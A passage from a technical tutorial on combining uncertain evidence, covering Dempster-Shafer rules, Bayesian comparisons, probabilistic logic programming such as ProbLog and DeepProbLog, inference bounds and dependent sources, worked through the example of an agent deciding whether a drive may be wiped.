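In one of the Australian note's examples, two sensors assign masses of 0.7 and 0.6 to the same type of friendly target and the rest of their mass to other single types. Dempster's rule raises the belief in that type to 0.91, while Yager's rule lowers it to 0.42.

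The order of the sources also matters under Yager's rule. Suppose the camera and a log each assign 0.9 to "scratch" and 0.1 to ignorance, while the inventory assigns 0.9 to "live" and 0.1 to ignorance. If the agent combines the camera with the inventory and then adds the log, the belief in "scratch" is 0.83. If it combines the camera with the log and then adds the inventory, the belief is 0.10. Dempster's rule gives 0.91 in any order. In Sulc's classifier, the order hardly mattered and changed no image's label, but its three branches seldom conflicted.

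The union rule is also cautious. It makes sense if the engineer knows only that at least one source is right, but its result becomes vaguer even when the sources agree. Here both sources favor scratch, yet the belief in it falls to 0.35.

With two sources, an engineer can postpone choosing between Dempster's, Smets's and Yager's rules by storing the four numbers from the multiplication (0.66, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.19), since all three results can be calculated from them. High conflict before a wipe is a reason to check the sources again, provided the alarm level accounts for the number of sources and how much belief each one leaves uncommitted.

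### Comparisons with Bayesian methods

Most experiments comparing the two theories simulate military identification, and their results depend heavily on how the experimenters turned sensor data into masses.

In *Sensor Fusion Architectures for Ballistic Missile Defense*, Maurer, Schirmer and colleagues (2006) simulated an interceptor that has to distinguish a warhead from a booster and a control module. Two sensors measured each object at 12 successive times, and the team averaged the results of 1,000 runs. When they assigned all the belief mass to single objects, Dempster's rule reduced to Bayes' theorem, so the two methods gave identical results.

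The team then tried two ways of distributing mass over sets. Suppose one measurement gives the warhead a probability of 0.5, the booster 0.3 and the control module 0.2.

| Set | First assignment | Second assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Warhead or booster | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Any of the three | 0.70 | 0.28 |

The first assignment gives the warhead only the amount by which its probability exceeds the booster's. The second gives the warhead its full probability and puts the remainder on sets that also contain the warhead. When the sensors separated the objects well, both assignments quickly agreed with the Bayesian result. With weak sensors, the first settled below the Bayesian probability, while the second rose faster and settled above it.

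Maurer and colleagues preferred the second assignment. But the Bayesian network used the same distributions that generated the measurements, so a value higher than the network's probably reflects overconfidence, not better use of the evidence. The team was developing a Bayesian system and acknowledged that the scenario was perfectly suited to one. None of the sensors reported a set of objects, the kind of reading Dempster-Shafer theory was meant to handle. The experiment mainly shows that the choice of masses can move the answer in either direction.

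Peri, at the same laboratory, had found a similar dependence in 2001. With masses taken from a textbook, the Dempster-Shafer classifier identified 58% of targets correctly after five measurements, averaged over four test conditions, against 70% for the Bayesian classifier, though its results varied less between conditions. With different masses, the two classifiers did equally well when their assumed distributions were right, and the Dempster-Shafer classifier did slightly better when those distributions were wrong. Peri used simple invented distributions and called for tests on more realistic data.

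Buede and Girardi compared how quickly the Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer methods approached their long-run results in a wide range of aircraft scenarios, some with missing reports or reports matched to the wrong aircraft. The Bayesian results converged much faster. However, Buede had already defended Bayesian identification against Bogler, and measuring speed of convergence favors a method that commits early. A fast result can also be wrong. Speed is valuable when a missile is approaching, but an agent that can wait a day before wiping a drive gains little from it.

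Maskell builds Bayesian models that reproduce the useful behavior of Smets's model, including its handling of conflict, and treats Smets's model as an approximation to them that needs less computation. Maskell did not test the theories against each other, but accepts that limited computing time may justify the approximation and leaves open which applications would suffer from it. An engineer who can measure likelihoods and base rates therefore has little reason to abandon Bayes' rule. Belief functions are more attractive when a source reports sets of possibilities and nobody has the counts needed to divide its support among the members of each set.

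### The number of sets

A set of n labels has 2ⁿ subsets, including the empty one. Three labels have 8 subsets, ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. Dempster's rule takes each pair of subsets with mass, one from each source, and multiplies their masses, so combining two sources that use all the subsets of twenty labels would take about a trillion multiplications.

The number of sets grows even faster when facts are combined. Three yes-or-no facts about a drive have 8 joint states and therefore 256 sets of joint states. Ten such facts have 1,024 joint states, and the number of sets has 309 digits.

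Encoding each source as commonalities reduces the work. The *commonality* of a set is the total mass on all sets that contain it, and combining two sources only requires multiplying their commonalities for each set. For drive 7, the commonalities of "scratch" are 0.9 and 0.8, so the combined commonality is 0.72. Subtracting the combined mass of 0.06 on "either" gives the 0.66 found earlier. This method still has to store a number for every set.

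Most practical systems therefore allow mass on only a few sets. Sulc uses the single labels and the set of all labels, so ten labels need only 11 numbers. But such a system can't represent the record "not production", because {scratch, archive} isn't one of its sets.

### A classifier's output as combined evidence

Denœux shows that many ordinary classifiers already perform a Dempster-Shafer calculation in their last layer. That layer multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results. Denœux treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence that supports one label if its contribution is positive and the other if it is negative.

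If a piece of evidence gives a label a mass of s and leaves the rest to ignorance, its *weight of evidence* is

w = −ln(1 − s)

Under Dempster's rule, weights for the same label add up. Let w⁺ be the total for "idle" and w⁻ the total for "busy". Rescaling the combined plausibilities to add up to 1 gives

P(idle) = 1 / (1 + exp(w⁻ − w⁺))

A two-label classifier computes its probability with this same formula. As with softmax logits, only the difference between the totals affects the result, and a reading of 0.95 for "idle" requires a difference of 2.94.

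| Weight for idle | Weight for busy | Conflict | Reading for idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.94 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 5.94 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The screen may show nothing to suggest that the drive is busy, or it may show strong evidence on both sides, such as a green status light next to a moving progress bar. Likewise, a reading of 0.5 may come from no evidence or from strong evidence that cancels out. An agent that could detect the conflict would know when to look more closely.

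However, the trained network doesn't determine these masses uniquely. Each feature's contribution includes a constant, and only the sum of the constants affects the output. Adding 3 to one constant and subtracting 3 from another changes the conflict but not the predictions. Denœux resolves this by choosing the least informative mass function that fits. The conflict depends partly on this convention, so an engineer should test whether it predicts errors before the agent relies on it. The calculation also treats the features as independent evidence, although they all come from the same image.

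### Random-set networks

A *random-set neural network* directly outputs a belief value for each of a number of sets of labels. A random set is a random quantity whose values are sets. During training, the target for a set is 1 if the set contains the true label and 0 otherwise. The software then converts the predicted beliefs to masses, and converts the masses to pignistic probabilities, which are used to choose a label.

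Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2023), in *Random-Set Neural Networks*, keep the number of sets manageable by fixing how many they add. They group images by their features in an already trained network, find the labels whose groups overlap most, and add only those combinations to the single labels. They add 20 sets for ten labels, which gives the network 30 outputs, and 3,000 sets for ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

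The paper's 2025 version compares the method with a standard network and an ensemble of five networks. All three were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Here the AUROC measures how well the uncertainty scores separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

| Measure | Random-set network | Ensemble of five | Standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 92.7% | 92.1% |
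| Expected calibration error | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.067 |
| AUROC, house numbers | 0.949 | 0.938 | 0.931 |
| AUROC, landscapes and buildings | 0.974 | 0.943 | 0.878 |

The random-set network was as fast as the standard one. The gap between the upper and lower probabilities of its top label averaged 0.007 on familiar photographs, 0.26 on house numbers and 0.59 on the scenes. The gap was much less useful on ImageNet, where it averaged 0.24 on familiar images and 0.27 on a set of deliberately difficult unfamiliar ones. Manchingal and colleagues retrained the competing methods with one common recipe instead of tuning each separately, which makes the conditions equal but may not show every competitor at its best.

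The training targets also raise a doubt about what the gap means. A target of 1 for every set that contains the true label is equivalent to a mass of 1 on that label alone. No training example therefore represents ignorance, and the network puts mass on larger sets only when it fails to reach its targets. Such failures may well correlate with a lack of data, but the training does not guarantee this. Evidential deep learning has a similar weakness.

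These networks don't solve the problem of the rebuilding drive either. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on the method, leaves out the empty set because a network trained only on known labels can't learn what "none of these" looks like. *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (2026) extends the approach to graphs, and *A neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (2026) adds logical constraints between broad and narrow categories.

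### Conflict inside a network

A network can also apply a combination rule to its own branches, and its choice of rule affects training. Training adjusts each weight using a gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would alter the result. Dempster's rule divides by 1 − κ, where κ is the conflict between the branches, so its gradients grow without limit as κ approaches 1. Sulc calculated a largest gradient of 1.33 at a conflict of 0.25 and about 5,000 at 0.9998. Under Yager's rule, the gradient never exceeds 1.

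*Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) keeps Dempster's rule, arguing that its normalization penalizes conflicting evidence, and avoids overflow by treating any conflict above 0.999 as 0.999. But normalization scales up whatever the sources share, even when it is very little. In Zadeh's example, normalizing with this cap would raise the mass of the shared possibility from 0.0001 to 0.1, and the masses would add up to 0.1 instead of 1.

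Sulc tested both rules on 10,000 photographs that about 50 people each had labeled. The networks had no information about how much the people disagreed. On the 10% of photographs with the most disagreement, the average mass on ignorance was 0.044 under Yager's rule and 0.005 under Dempster's. The two rules ranked the photographs about equally well, so an engineer who recalibrated the scores could use either. Even 0.044 is small for photographs that people disagree about, and an agent that expected a large number would miss the ignorance. These figures come from a single training run.

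In Sulc's tests, Dempster's rule was better than Yager's at detecting unfamiliar images, with an average AUROC of 0.912 against 0.860. An ensemble of five ordinary networks reached 0.954 without belief functions, so it is a strong alternative for an engineer who can run several networks.

### If-then rules

The drive agent also has to apply if-then rules to its combined readings. Pearl argues in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* that the usual ways of encoding such rules as belief functions lead to counterintuitive conclusions when a program chains rules together or reasons backward from a failed prediction.

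A common way to encode the rule "if the backup job ran, the backup is good" with a strength of 0.9 is to put 0.9 on the set of cases in which the job didn't run or the backup is good, and 0.1 on ignorance. If a test restore then shows that the backup is bad, the 0.9 moves to "the job didn't run". But if the job runs on 99% of nights and produces a bad backup on 10% of those, only about 9% of bad backups occur because the job didn't run. Adding the 99% as another mass function corrects the answer, but an agent without that figure would give a belief of 0.9 to an explanation that is usually wrong.

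## Applying rules to uncertain facts with probabilistic logic

Encoding an if-then rule as a belief function can give a wrong answer when a program reasons backward from a failed test restore. The main probabilistic logic programming languages avoid this by treating rules as certain and attaching all uncertainty to facts.

### Possible worlds

ProbLog is a probabilistic version of Prolog. Its programs contain ordinary rules and *probabilistic facts*, each of which carries a probability of being true. Suppose a backup of drive 7 exists on tape with a probability of 0.8 and in the cloud with a probability of 0.5. The drive agent's policy is then:

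```
0.92::scratch(drive7).
0.95::idle(drive7).
0.8::on_tape(drive7).
0.5::in_cloud(drive7).

backed_up(D) :- on_tape(D).
backed_up(D) :- in_cloud(D).
may_wipe(D) :- scratch(D), idle(D), backed_up(D).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and".

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) explain the meaning of such a program through *possible worlds*. A world is one choice of which probabilistic facts are true and which are false. Its probability is a product over all the facts:

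P(w) = Π_{f true in w} p_f × Π_{f false in w} (1 − p_f)

Multiplying in this way assumes that the facts are independent of one another, which is often doubtful. Within each world, the rules work exactly as in Prolog. The probability of a conclusion q is the total probability of the worlds that entail it:

P(q) = Σ_{w entails q} P(w)

The two backup facts give four combinations:

| On tape | In the cloud | Probability | Backed up |
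|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.40 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.40 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 0.10 | Yes |
| No | No | 0.10 | No |

The first three rows add up to 0.90. Adding 0.8 and 0.5 would give 1.3, because that counts the first row twice. The whole program has 16 worlds. Three of them permit a wipe, with probabilities of 0.350, 0.350 and 0.087, which add up to 0.787.

Working with whole worlds also prevents errors when two conditions depend on the same fact. Suppose the operator adds a fourth condition, that a copy must exist on tape. Multiplying 0.787 by 0.8 gives 0.63, but this counts the uncertainty about the tape twice. The correct probability is 0.70, the total for the worlds that meet all four conditions.

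To reason from evidence back to its causes, ProbLog discards the worlds that contradict the evidence and rescales the probabilities of the rest. For the failed test restore, this gives the correct probability of about 0.09 that the backup job didn't run, whereas the belief-function rule gives 0.9. ProbLog requires a probability for every uncertain fact, so the programmer has to specify how often the job runs.

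### Neural predicates

DeepProbLog differs from ProbLog only in that neural networks can supply the probabilities. The programmer declares a *neural predicate*, for example one that uses a network to label a screenshot "idle" or "busy". When a query needs that fact, the software runs the network and inserts its outputs into the program as ordinary probabilities. If the outputs are 0.95 for "idle" and 0.05 for "busy", the reasoner uses both, so the network passes it a soft decision.

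DeepProbLog requires the neural network's outputs to be normalized but doesn't check whether they are calibrated, so an overconfident network leads to overconfident conclusions. *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (Azzolini, Riguzzi and Swift, 2025) suggests replacing these outputs with frequencies from a test set, which show how often each detected label was correct and what the true label was when it wasn't.

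DeepProbLog can also train the network from labels on the final answer. Manhaeve and colleagues used pairs of handwritten digits labeled only with their sum. Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1, and gives the second image 0.2 and 0.6. The sum is 1 if one digit is 0 and the other is 1, so the probability of that sum is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50. If the label is 1, training adjusts the network to raise this probability. A small increase in the first image's probability of being a 0 raises it by 0.6 times that increase, while the same increase for a 1 raises it by 0.2 times, so training mainly pushes the first image toward 0.

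With 30,000 training pairs, Manhaeve and colleagues got 97.2% of test sums right, compared with 93.5% for an ordinary network that predicted the sum directly. With 300 pairs the figures were 67% and 24%, although DeepProbLog's accuracy varied widely between runs. The digit network also worked without further training in a program that adds two-digit numbers, with 93.4% accuracy. An engineer could train the drive agent's screen reader in a similar way, using audits of whether each wipe was permissible. But final answers don't always determine the individual facts, so the network may learn a *reasoning shortcut*, a wrong mapping that still gives the right answers in training.

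Combining two readings of the same fact takes more care than combining two kinds of backup. Suppose the console gives "idle" a probability of 0.6 and the disk monitor gives it 0.01. If a programmer writes a separate rule to derive "idle" from each reading, ProbLog treats them as two separate ways for the drive to be idle and returns 1 − 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.604, so the monitor's strong evidence against "idle" has almost no effect. Bayes' rule gives about 0.015, if idle and busy were equally likely beforehand and the errors are independent. Hinnerichs, Manhaeve and colleagues (2024), in *Declarative Design of Neural Predicates in Neuro-Symbolic Systems*, point out that a neural predicate models the probability of a label given an image. This is a posterior, so the programmer should divide out the prior before combining reports about one fact.

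### Markov logic and probabilistic soft logic

Markov logic, described by Richardson and Domingos (2006) in *Markov logic networks*, gives each formula a weight, so that a world that violates the formula becomes less probable but not impossible. The probability of a world is proportional to exp(Σ w_i n_i), where w_i is the weight of formula i and n_i is the number of its instances that are true in that world. A weight is therefore the logarithm of the odds between two worlds that differ only in whether one instance of the formula holds. Suppose the only formula is "if the job ran, the backup is good", with a weight of 2.2, or odds of about 9. If the job ran, the backup is good with a probability of 0.9. But the formula also lowers the probability that the job ran from 0.5 to 0.36, and after a failed restore it gives a probability of 0.9 that the job didn't run, the same misleading figure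 as the belief-function rule. Richardson and Domingos recommend giving each basic statement its own weight, which roughly captures how common it is, and learning all the weights together. Markov logic can still produce useful results when its formulas contradict each other, for example because several people wrote them.

In probabilistic soft logic, a number between 0 and 1 is a degree of truth. "A and B" has the value max(0, A + B − 1), so drive 7's three readings give 0.92 + 0.95 + 0.90 − 2 = 0.77. "A or B" has the value min(1, A + B), so "on tape or in the cloud" has the value 1, and using that in place of 0.90 raises the result to 0.87. Dickens, Pryor and colleagues (2024), in *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems*, describe a neural version that turns each rule into a linear inequality and penalizes truth values according to how far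 they violate it. The program then looks for the values with the lowest total penalty, a convex problem that standard optimizers can solve efficiently. The result is a compromise between the rules and doesn't measure how often a wipe would be permissible, so an engineer would have to check it against outcomes before comparing it with a cut-off of 0.90.

### The cost of exact inference

Each additional fact doubles the number of worlds. Ten drives with four facts each have 2⁴⁰ worlds, or about a trillion. Adding up the probabilities of the worlds that satisfy a formula is called *weighted model counting*. It is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. All known exact algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

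Many queries are much easier than the worst case. ProbLog first removes everything irrelevant to the query, so a question about drive 7 involves only 16 worlds, however many drives the company has. It then compiles the remaining formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications. For the wipe rule, the circuit is equivalent to

0.92 × 0.95 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.787

The compiler has rewritten "on tape or in the cloud" as "on tape, or not on tape but in the cloud". These alternatives can't both be true, so the program can add their probabilities.

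Compilation is usually the slow part. In the largest program that Manhaeve and colleagues tested, preparing the circuit took 1.3 seconds per example on average, while running the network and evaluating the circuit took 0.05 seconds. The circuit depends only on the rules and the query, so the drive agent can compile its policy once and insert new readings for each drive. Reusing the circuit doesn't help if it is exponentially large.

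Sampling avoids building a circuit by drawing random worlds and counting how many of them permit a wipe. With 10,000 independent samples, the estimate for drive 7 would usually be within 0.01 of 0.787. Rare events are harder to estimate. If a disaster has a probability of 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that none of the 10,000 samples would include it. Markov logic programs often use *Gibbs sampling*, which repeatedly changes part of a world instead of drawing a new one, so successive samples are correlated. Richardson and Domingos found that this method didn't converge in reasonable time when they used it to learn weights.

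### Bounds that can settle a decision

A search can also stop early and still give guaranteed limits. Valentin, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference*, fix one uncertain value at a time and check whether the values fixed so far already settle the conclusion. The lower bound starts at 0 and the upper bound at 1. When a case proves the conclusion, the program adds the probability of that case to the lower bound. When a case refutes it, the program subtracts the probability from the upper bound. For drive 7, the search could proceed like this:

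| Case | Probability | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not scratch | 0.080 | 0 | 0.920 |
| Scratch but busy | 0.046 | 0 | 0.874 |
| Scratch, idle, on tape | 0.699 | 0.699 | 0.874 |
| Scratch, idle, only in the cloud | 0.087 | 0.787 | 0.874 |
| Scratch, idle, no backup | 0.087 | 0.787 | 0.787 |

If the operator requires a probability of at least 0.90 for the whole rule, the agent can refuse after the second row, before it has considered the backups. With a threshold of 0.60, it can approve the wipe after the third row. The program can also return a single estimate, the square root of the product of the two bounds, which would be 0.78 after the third row. The agent should use the lower bound when deciding whether to wipe, because the estimate can be too high.

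Some faster methods don't give both a lower and an upper bound. Scallop, another neural logic system, can keep only the most probable proofs of a conclusion. If it kept only one proof that drive 7 may be wiped, it would return 0.699, which is cautious because it is too low. But if the query asked whether a wipe would violate the policy, keeping only the most probable reason, a missing backup, would return 0.10. This would understate the risk, because the full probability of a violation is 0.213.

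Valentin and colleagues tested their search on sums of two numbers written as images of digits. The table gives the average reasoning time per training example. "Timed out" means at least one run exceeded six hours.

| Digits in each number | DeepProbLog | Exact search | Search with a 0.05-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 s | 0.001 s | 0.003 s |
| 2 | 0.478 s | 0.010 s | 0.016 s |
| 3 | Timed out | 0.108 s | 0.051 s |
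| 4 | Timed out | 1.249 s | 0.054 s |

With four digits, the exact search was 83% accurate and the time-limited search 84%, a difference well within the variation between runs. A-NeSI, which trains a network to approximate the reasoning, took about half as long as the time-limited search but reached at most 66%. Exact search still takes roughly ten times longer for each extra digit. Addition also suits this method because a partial sum often rules out an answer early. The comparison measured time and accuracy but not how close the bounds were when the search stopped.

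The bounds cover only the error from stopping the calculation early. If the 0.95 for "idle" should have been 0.80, or the facts aren't independent, the true probability can lie outside them.

### Uncertain probabilities

Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Logic Programming with Beta-Distributed Random Variables*, keep track of how much evidence supports each probability by replacing it with a *beta distribution*, the two-label version of the Dirichlet distribution. After r good and s bad test restores, starting from a uniform prior, its mean and variance are

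μ = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2), σ² = μ(1 − μ) / (r + s + 3)

Eight good restores out of eight give a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.09.

The rules then operate on these distributions. For "X and Y", the means multiply, and the variance of the product is

σ_X² μ_Y² + σ_Y² μ_X² + σ_X² σ_Y²

To combine alternatives that can't both be true, the program adds their means and their variances. It then approximates each result with a new beta distribution.

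Other programs use probability intervals. *Credal* methods work with a set of probability distributions and report the lowest and highest probability that any of them gives a conclusion. *On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2017) develops this approach for logic programs. The interval can come from the facts, as in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026), where each move of a robot succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, so two successful moves in a row have a probability between 0.36 and 0.81. The system in *dPASP* (2023) calculates such limits by expressing the query's probability with polynomials and finding its minimum and maximum.

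An interval can also come from rules that leave a question open. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that one ticket releases drive 7 for reuse, and a 0.4 probability that a second ticket releases either drive 7 or drive 8 without specifying which. *Solving Decision Theory Problems with Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (2024) includes an example with the same structure. It uses *answer sets*, each of which is one way of settling the open questions that the rules allow. A world counts toward the lower probability if the conclusion holds in every answer set, and toward the upper probability if it holds in at least one. The worlds with the first ticket contribute 0.30 to both. The world with only the second ticket contributes 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 to the upper probability alone, so the probability that drive 7 is released lies between 0.30 and 0.58. The two limits coincide if every world has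 exactly one answer set (*Fast Inference for Probabilistic Answer Set Programs via the Residual Program*, 2024). A world with contradictory rules has no answer set and counts toward neither limit, so the software should report the probability of such worlds separately.

Azzolini and colleagues added Dempster-Shafer mass functions to logic programs. In their example, a drone's vision model assigns mass to specific labels, such as "Chevy", and broader ones, such as "passenger vehicle". The rules then produce a belief and a plausibility for each conclusion. They proved that the calculation has a structure that existing systems such as ProbLog could implement.

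To compare the methods on the wipe rule, suppose "scratch" and "idle" have known probabilities of 0.92 and 0.95, while the evidence for "backed up" is that all eight test restores succeeded. A uniform prior is equivalent to adding two restores, one good and one bad. A credal version can allow any split of those two, so the probability of "backed up" lies between 0.80 and 1.00. The corresponding mass function assigns 0.8 to "backed up" and 0.2 to ignorance.

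| Method | Backed up | Wipe permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Single probability | 0.90 | 0.787 |
| Beta distribution | 0.90, standard deviation 0.09 | 0.787, standard deviation 0.08 |
| Credal interval | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.699 to 0.874 |
| Belief and plausibility | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.699 to 0.874 |

The last two intervals happen to match the search bounds after the third step, but only further evidence, such as more test restores, can narrow them, not more computation. The true frequency could also fall outside these intervals. Under the beta distribution, there is a 13% chance that fewer than 80% of such backups are good.

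Cerutti and colleagues compared the methods in simulations where they knew the true probabilities. For a small tree-shaped network with ten observations, the typical errors (root mean square) were:

| Method | Actual error | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| Beta distributions | 0.151 | 0.199 |
| Credal network | 0.163 | 0.201 |
| Belief functions | 0.153 | 0.087 |

The belief-function method was about as accurate as the others but much too confident. The test favored the beta-distribution method, because the simulation drew the true probabilities from the same uniform distribution that it used as its prior. With 50 observations, the beta method's predicted error was 0.095, well above its actual error of 0.056, partly because its rules ignore correlations between intermediate results.

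A simple example shows how much correlations between terms can matter. A backup is on one of two tapes, nobody knows which, and an operator chooses a tape by flipping a fair coin. If p is the probability that the backup is on the first tape, the chance of choosing correctly is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. The credal method gives exactly 0.5. Dempster-Shafer theory gives a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, because all the mass is on "either tape" and no outcome of the flip implies that the choice is correct. The 2018 beta rules give a mean of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.20, because they treat the two terms as independent, although one falls by exactly as much as the other rises. In *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits*, Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) carry the covariances between terms through the circuit, which reduces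 the standard deviation in this example to zero. They report better estimates of epistemic uncertainty than the earlier methods give, with only modestly more computation than single probabilities require.

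## Handling facts that depend on one another

Most of the calculations so far assume that errors are independent, both across several readings of one fact and across the different facts in a rule. If the errors are not independent, the result can be too high or too low.

### Counting one piece of evidence twice

Suppose two vision models read the same screenshot and both output "idle" for a drive. Each gives that output for 90% of idle drives and 10% of busy ones, a likelihood ratio of 9. With even prior odds, one reading gives a 0.90 probability that the drive is idle. Multiplying both ratios gives odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of 0.988. But if the two models always make the same mistakes, the second reading adds no evidence and the probability is still 0.90. Multiplying the ratios then puts the chance of error at 1.2% when it is actually 10%.

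Most pairs of models fall somewhere between these extremes. A Bayesian network can represent this if the engineer adds the shared cause as a variable, which here is what the console displays. Suppose the console displays the wrong state 8% of the time, and each model independently misreads the display 2.4% of the time. Each model alone still has a ratio of about 9, but two readings of "idle" together have a ratio of

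(0.92 × 0.976² + 0.08 × 0.024²) / (0.08 × 0.976² + 0.92 × 0.024²) = 11.4

This gives a probability of 0.92. A hundred more models reading the same console couldn't raise the ratio above 0.92/0.08 = 11.5, but a process list from the drive's own machine could.

An engineer can test whether two models share errors by counting how often both are wrong about the same drive. In 200 checked cases, both would be wrong about twice if their errors were independent, but about 15 times with the faulty console.

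### Limits that need no assumption

If nobody knows how the facts depend on one another, the *Fréchet bounds* still limit the probability of a conclusion. For n facts with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, they are

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all are true) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one is true) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

For drive 7's three readings, the first line gives a range of 0.77 to 0.90, the same range that Suppes's bound and the weakest premise gave earlier. Without knowing anything about dependence, the agent can wipe the drive if the operator requires a probability of 0.75 and refuse if the operator requires 0.95. If the operator requires 0.80, the agent has to find out more.

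The second line matters when "backed up" means that a copy exists on tape (probability 0.8) or in the cloud (0.5). Assuming independence gives a probability of 0.90, but without that assumption it can be anything from 0.80 to 1.00. Using that range instead of 0.90 puts the probability that the wipe is permissible between 0.67 and 0.92.

When errors tend to occur together, all the conditions for a wipe are more likely to hold than if the errors were independent, so multiplying their probabilities is cautious. But at least one of several safeguards is less likely to work. If two backups each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. If one expired password can stop both, the chance may be as high as one in 1,000.

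The bounds also apply to repeated readings. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both output "idle" for at least 80% of idle drives and at most 10% of busy ones. Their combined likelihood ratio is therefore at least 8, which gives a probability of at least 0.89. That minimum is slightly below the 0.90 from one reading, so agreement between sources with unknown dependence can't be relied on to raise the probability.

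A program that applies the bounds one step at a time can produce needlessly wide intervals. For example, it would give "on tape and not on tape" a probability between 0 and 0.2, although the statement cannot be true. The exact method treats the probability of each possible world as an unknown, requires the totals to match the known probabilities of the facts, and finds the smallest and largest probability of the conclusion. This is a linear program, which standard solvers handle well when there are few facts.

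### Covariance intersection

Sensor fusion has the same problem with measured quantities such as positions. If one robot sends its estimate to a second robot and receives back an estimate that combines both robots' data, the first robot may count its own measurement as new evidence. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, notes that the assumption of independent errors routinely fails in groups of cooperating machines. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes another case, in which a robot reuses an old map.

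The standard answer is *covariance intersection*. It combines two estimates x₁ and x₂, with covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ that describe their uncertainty, as follows:

Σ⁻¹ = wΣ₁⁻¹ + (1 − w)Σ₂⁻¹

x = Σ × [wΣ₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − w)Σ₂⁻¹x₂]

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually chooses it to minimize the resulting uncertainty. The ordinary formula for independent estimates gives both inverse matrices a weight of 1. Here the weights are w and 1 − w, which add up to 1, so evidence that appears in both estimates counts only once.

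Suppose one tool estimates that drive 7 holds 400 GB and another estimates 420 GB, each with a standard deviation of 10 GB. The formula for independent estimates gives 410 GB with a standard deviation of 7.1 GB. With equal weights, covariance intersection also gives 410 GB but leaves the standard deviation at 10 GB, which is correct if both tools make the same error. Covariance intersection can still reduce uncertainty when each estimate is more precise along a different axis. If one position estimate has variances of 1 and 4 along two axes and the other has 4 and 1, the combined variance is 1.6 along each axis, compared with 0.8 if the estimates were treated as independent.

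The result is *consistent* for every w, meaning that it never understates the uncertainty if neither input does. *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* (Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues) proves that no method gives a tighter bound for two estimates when their correlation is completely unknown. With three or more estimates, a tighter bound may exist. The result is pessimistic because, as *State Estimation* points out, the method can't use any independent information the sources contain.

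For labels, the closest equivalent is to raise each likelihood ratio to a power, with the powers adding up to 1, and multiply the results. Two ratios of 9 then give 9^0.5 × 9^0.5 = 9, or a probability of 0.90. This removes most of the double counting, but the Fréchet calculation shows that 0.90 isn't a strict lower limit.

### Overlapping evidence in Dempster-Shafer theory

Dempster's rule requires distinct evidence. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, explains this as counting no elementary item of evidence twice. Dempster himself excluded the opinions of people whose experiences overlap. If the agent enters the camera's masses for drive 7 twice, the rule raises the belief in "scratch" from 0.70 to 0.895.

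Denœux's *cautious rule* avoids this because it is *idempotent*, meaning that combining a mass function with itself changes nothing. It first breaks each source's masses into simple pieces of evidence, each supporting one label and leaving the rest of its mass uncommitted. For sources like these, the piece supporting label A has strength m(A) / (m(A) + m(Θ)).

| Piece of evidence | Camera | Inventory | Kept by the cautious rule |
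|---|---|---|---|
| For scratch | 0.778 | 0.625 | 0.778 |
| For live | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Dempster's rule would combine all four pieces. The cautious rule keeps only the strongest piece for each label and then combines those. After normalization, the results are:

| Rule | Scratch | Live | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |
| Cautious | 0.677 | 0.129 | 0.194 |
| Average of the masses | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.250 |

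The cautious belief in scratch is lower than the camera's own 0.70 because the inventory provided the stronger evidence for "live". The order of the sources doesn't affect the cautious rule's result. Averaging is also idempotent, but averaging two sources and then averaging the result with a third gives the third too much weight. *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (2017) warns that averaging assumes fully reliable sources and can lead to wrong decisions when they conflict strongly.

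If the camera and the inventory are independent, the cautious rule wastes evidence. *Combining partially independent belief functions* (2015) proposes a rule that moves between the cautious rule and the rule for independent sources, according to an estimated degree of independence. The paper tests its rule on random mass functions, so the results provide little evidence of how it would perform with real sensors.

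### Adding a shared cause to a logic program

ProbLog treats its probabilistic facts as independent, but its rules can make other facts depend on them. If one nightly job writes both backup copies, the programmer can make the job a fact of its own:

```
0.9::job_ran.
0.89::tape_ok.
0.56::upload_ok.

on_tape(drive7) :- job_ran, tape_ok.
in_cloud(drive7) :- job_ran, upload_ok.
```

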